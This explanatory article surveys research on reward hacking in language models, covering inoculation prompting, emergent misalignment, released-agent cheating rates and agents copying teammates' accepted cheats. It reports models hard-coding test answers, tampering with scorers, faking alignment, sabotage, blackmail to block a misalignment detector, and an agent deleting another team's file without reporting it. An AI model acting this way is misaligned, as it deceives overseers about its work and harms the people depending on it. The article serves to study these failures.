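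Researchers first thought the method worked because the prompt asks for cheating, which makes cheating an act of obedience, so training doesn't teach the model to disobey. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, one of the people who worked on the method came to doubt this. The newer explanation is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training on the data creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating character.

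The method can also work in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own exploits. Khalifa and colleagues added an inoculation prompt to training on their number game. The grader rewarded exploits throughout training. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated on nearly every problem during training, but almost never after the prompt was removed. This is strong evidence that a robust grader isn't always necessary if the aim is only to prevent cheating under ordinary prompts.

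Those models still learned how to cheat, but tied the behaviour to a prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this is part of how inoculation generally works. Across seven set-ups, they found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep learned traits, wanted or unwanted, from appearing in other contexts. When they varied the prompt's wording during training, the wanted trait came back, but so did more of the unwanted one. An experiment that only compares prompted training with unprompted testing can therefore make inoculation look better than it is.

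Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't teach the model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) used false claims about greatest common divisors to study models' tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. A good response has to reject the claim and give the right number, and inoculated models rarely learned to do both. This is a serious limit for coding models too. A model that spends training writing exploits on request gets little of the practice at solving problems that a better test suite would have given it.

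### How learned exploits spread to other behaviour

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found this in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, using real coding environments from the company's own training and synthetic documents about exploits. According to a summary of their work in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), the models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and carried out sabotage. The summary lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

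The first remedy supports those who want accurate graders, because it removes the rewarded exploits. The last supports Turner, because the models still cheated and earned reward for it, but did not become broadly misaligned. The models apparently learned different things from the same exploit depending on whether the prompt presented it as forbidden or acceptable.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both effects with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with wrong tests, and hints in the prompt described two exploits. The model could hard-code the expected answers or, as with the minimal grader, end the test process early. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so nearly every time.

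The researchers then measured misbehaviour unrelated to code. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a legal violation by a human colleague to gain influence. In another, it can use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misalignment. An automated auditor also tested the model in conversations and rated the conversations on eight measures. Jose and Stastny averaged all these results into a single score, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour.

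Five runs of ordinary training on the flawed tests ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly above those of models that never learned to cheat. Patching the grader's flaws prevented the increase, and so did a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour. In this experiment, patching the grader was therefore sufficient but not necessary to prevent the wider misbehaviour.

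A prompt helps only if developers control the training and remember to use it, so Jose and Stastny also tried to shape the model's attitude to cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged, and judged its own exploits more favourably. It then went through the same reinforcement learning and became more misaligned than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. Some of the increase came from the documents, which had already made the model do worse in the blackmail scenario.

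Similar documents that introduced a new idea could steer what the model learned. After reading that cheating models judge ethical questions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to reason that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can link cheating to another trait, but that theirs were too weak to undo the link that the model had learned in pretraining between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model in one environment, and more extensive training might undo that link.

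This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to make up for a flawed grader by first giving a model good values. The values Turner has in mind may go deeper than opinions about cheating, but a developer has to judge from the model's behaviour whether it has them, and in this case the behaviour was misleading.

Other attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models reliably learned to cheat, but only some became misaligned in other ways, and not consistently. The average rate of misalignment was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack, the opposite of what Anthropic found. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and the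 error bars too wide to conclude much about inoculation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* also found cheating without the severe misbehaviour.

The evidence for inoculation is stronger in supervised training. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. Prompts that requested the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts, so the benefit can't come only from tying the behaviour to an unfamiliar prompt.

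But the misalignment may reappear in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved well under standard tests, but gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts, including harmless ones that resembled the training prompt. Inoculation therefore removes some of the difficulty of grading but makes testing harder, because developers can't test every prompt that users will write.

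### Cheating by released models

Cheating remains common in some released models and rare in others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

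The table gives rates from Gray Swan's page and rates for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
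| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are large, but we can't infer their causes from the rates alone. A high rate might come from flawed graders that rewarded exploits during reinforcement learning, from a few cheating examples in earlier supervised training, or from honest examples with suspicious reasoning. A low rate might come from accurate graders, from safety training, or from an inoculation prompt that left the exploits available in other contexts. An agent can also behave well without having learned the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues recall one that seemed to seek a coin but had only learned to run to the right, where the coin always was.

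Differences in ability don't seem to explain the rates either. In July 2026, the news site CyberScoop reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The researchers suspected that developers' training and alignment techniques were the cause. That points to training in general but doesn't identify a specific mechanism.

A model's cheating rate can also change greatly without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all using released models with fixed parameters. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade special-casing and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete as specified.

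Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, labelled as accepted or rejected. Four per cent of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 per cent when it contained an accepted cheat. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't see the sentence.

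These problems are close to Turner's test for a reward optimizer, which is whether an agent prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The same model gave nearly opposite answers depending on what it had just read, so the test may describe a model's preferences in a particular context better than its preferences in general.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may just show the agent a method that works. To separate them, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed what the record said about it. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the first explanation. But 68 per cent is still high for a method the agents knew had been penalized. In another experiment, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing other agents' cheats,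 even though an AI reviewer had rejected 171 of those 172 cheats.

The effect could carry over to another problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record both times. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. The parameters had not changed, so the habit lasted only as long as the conversation. Later training on such conversations could make the cheating part of the model itself, but Vaid did not test this.

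In networks of 256 agents where no programs were labelled, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but they worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied exploits from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
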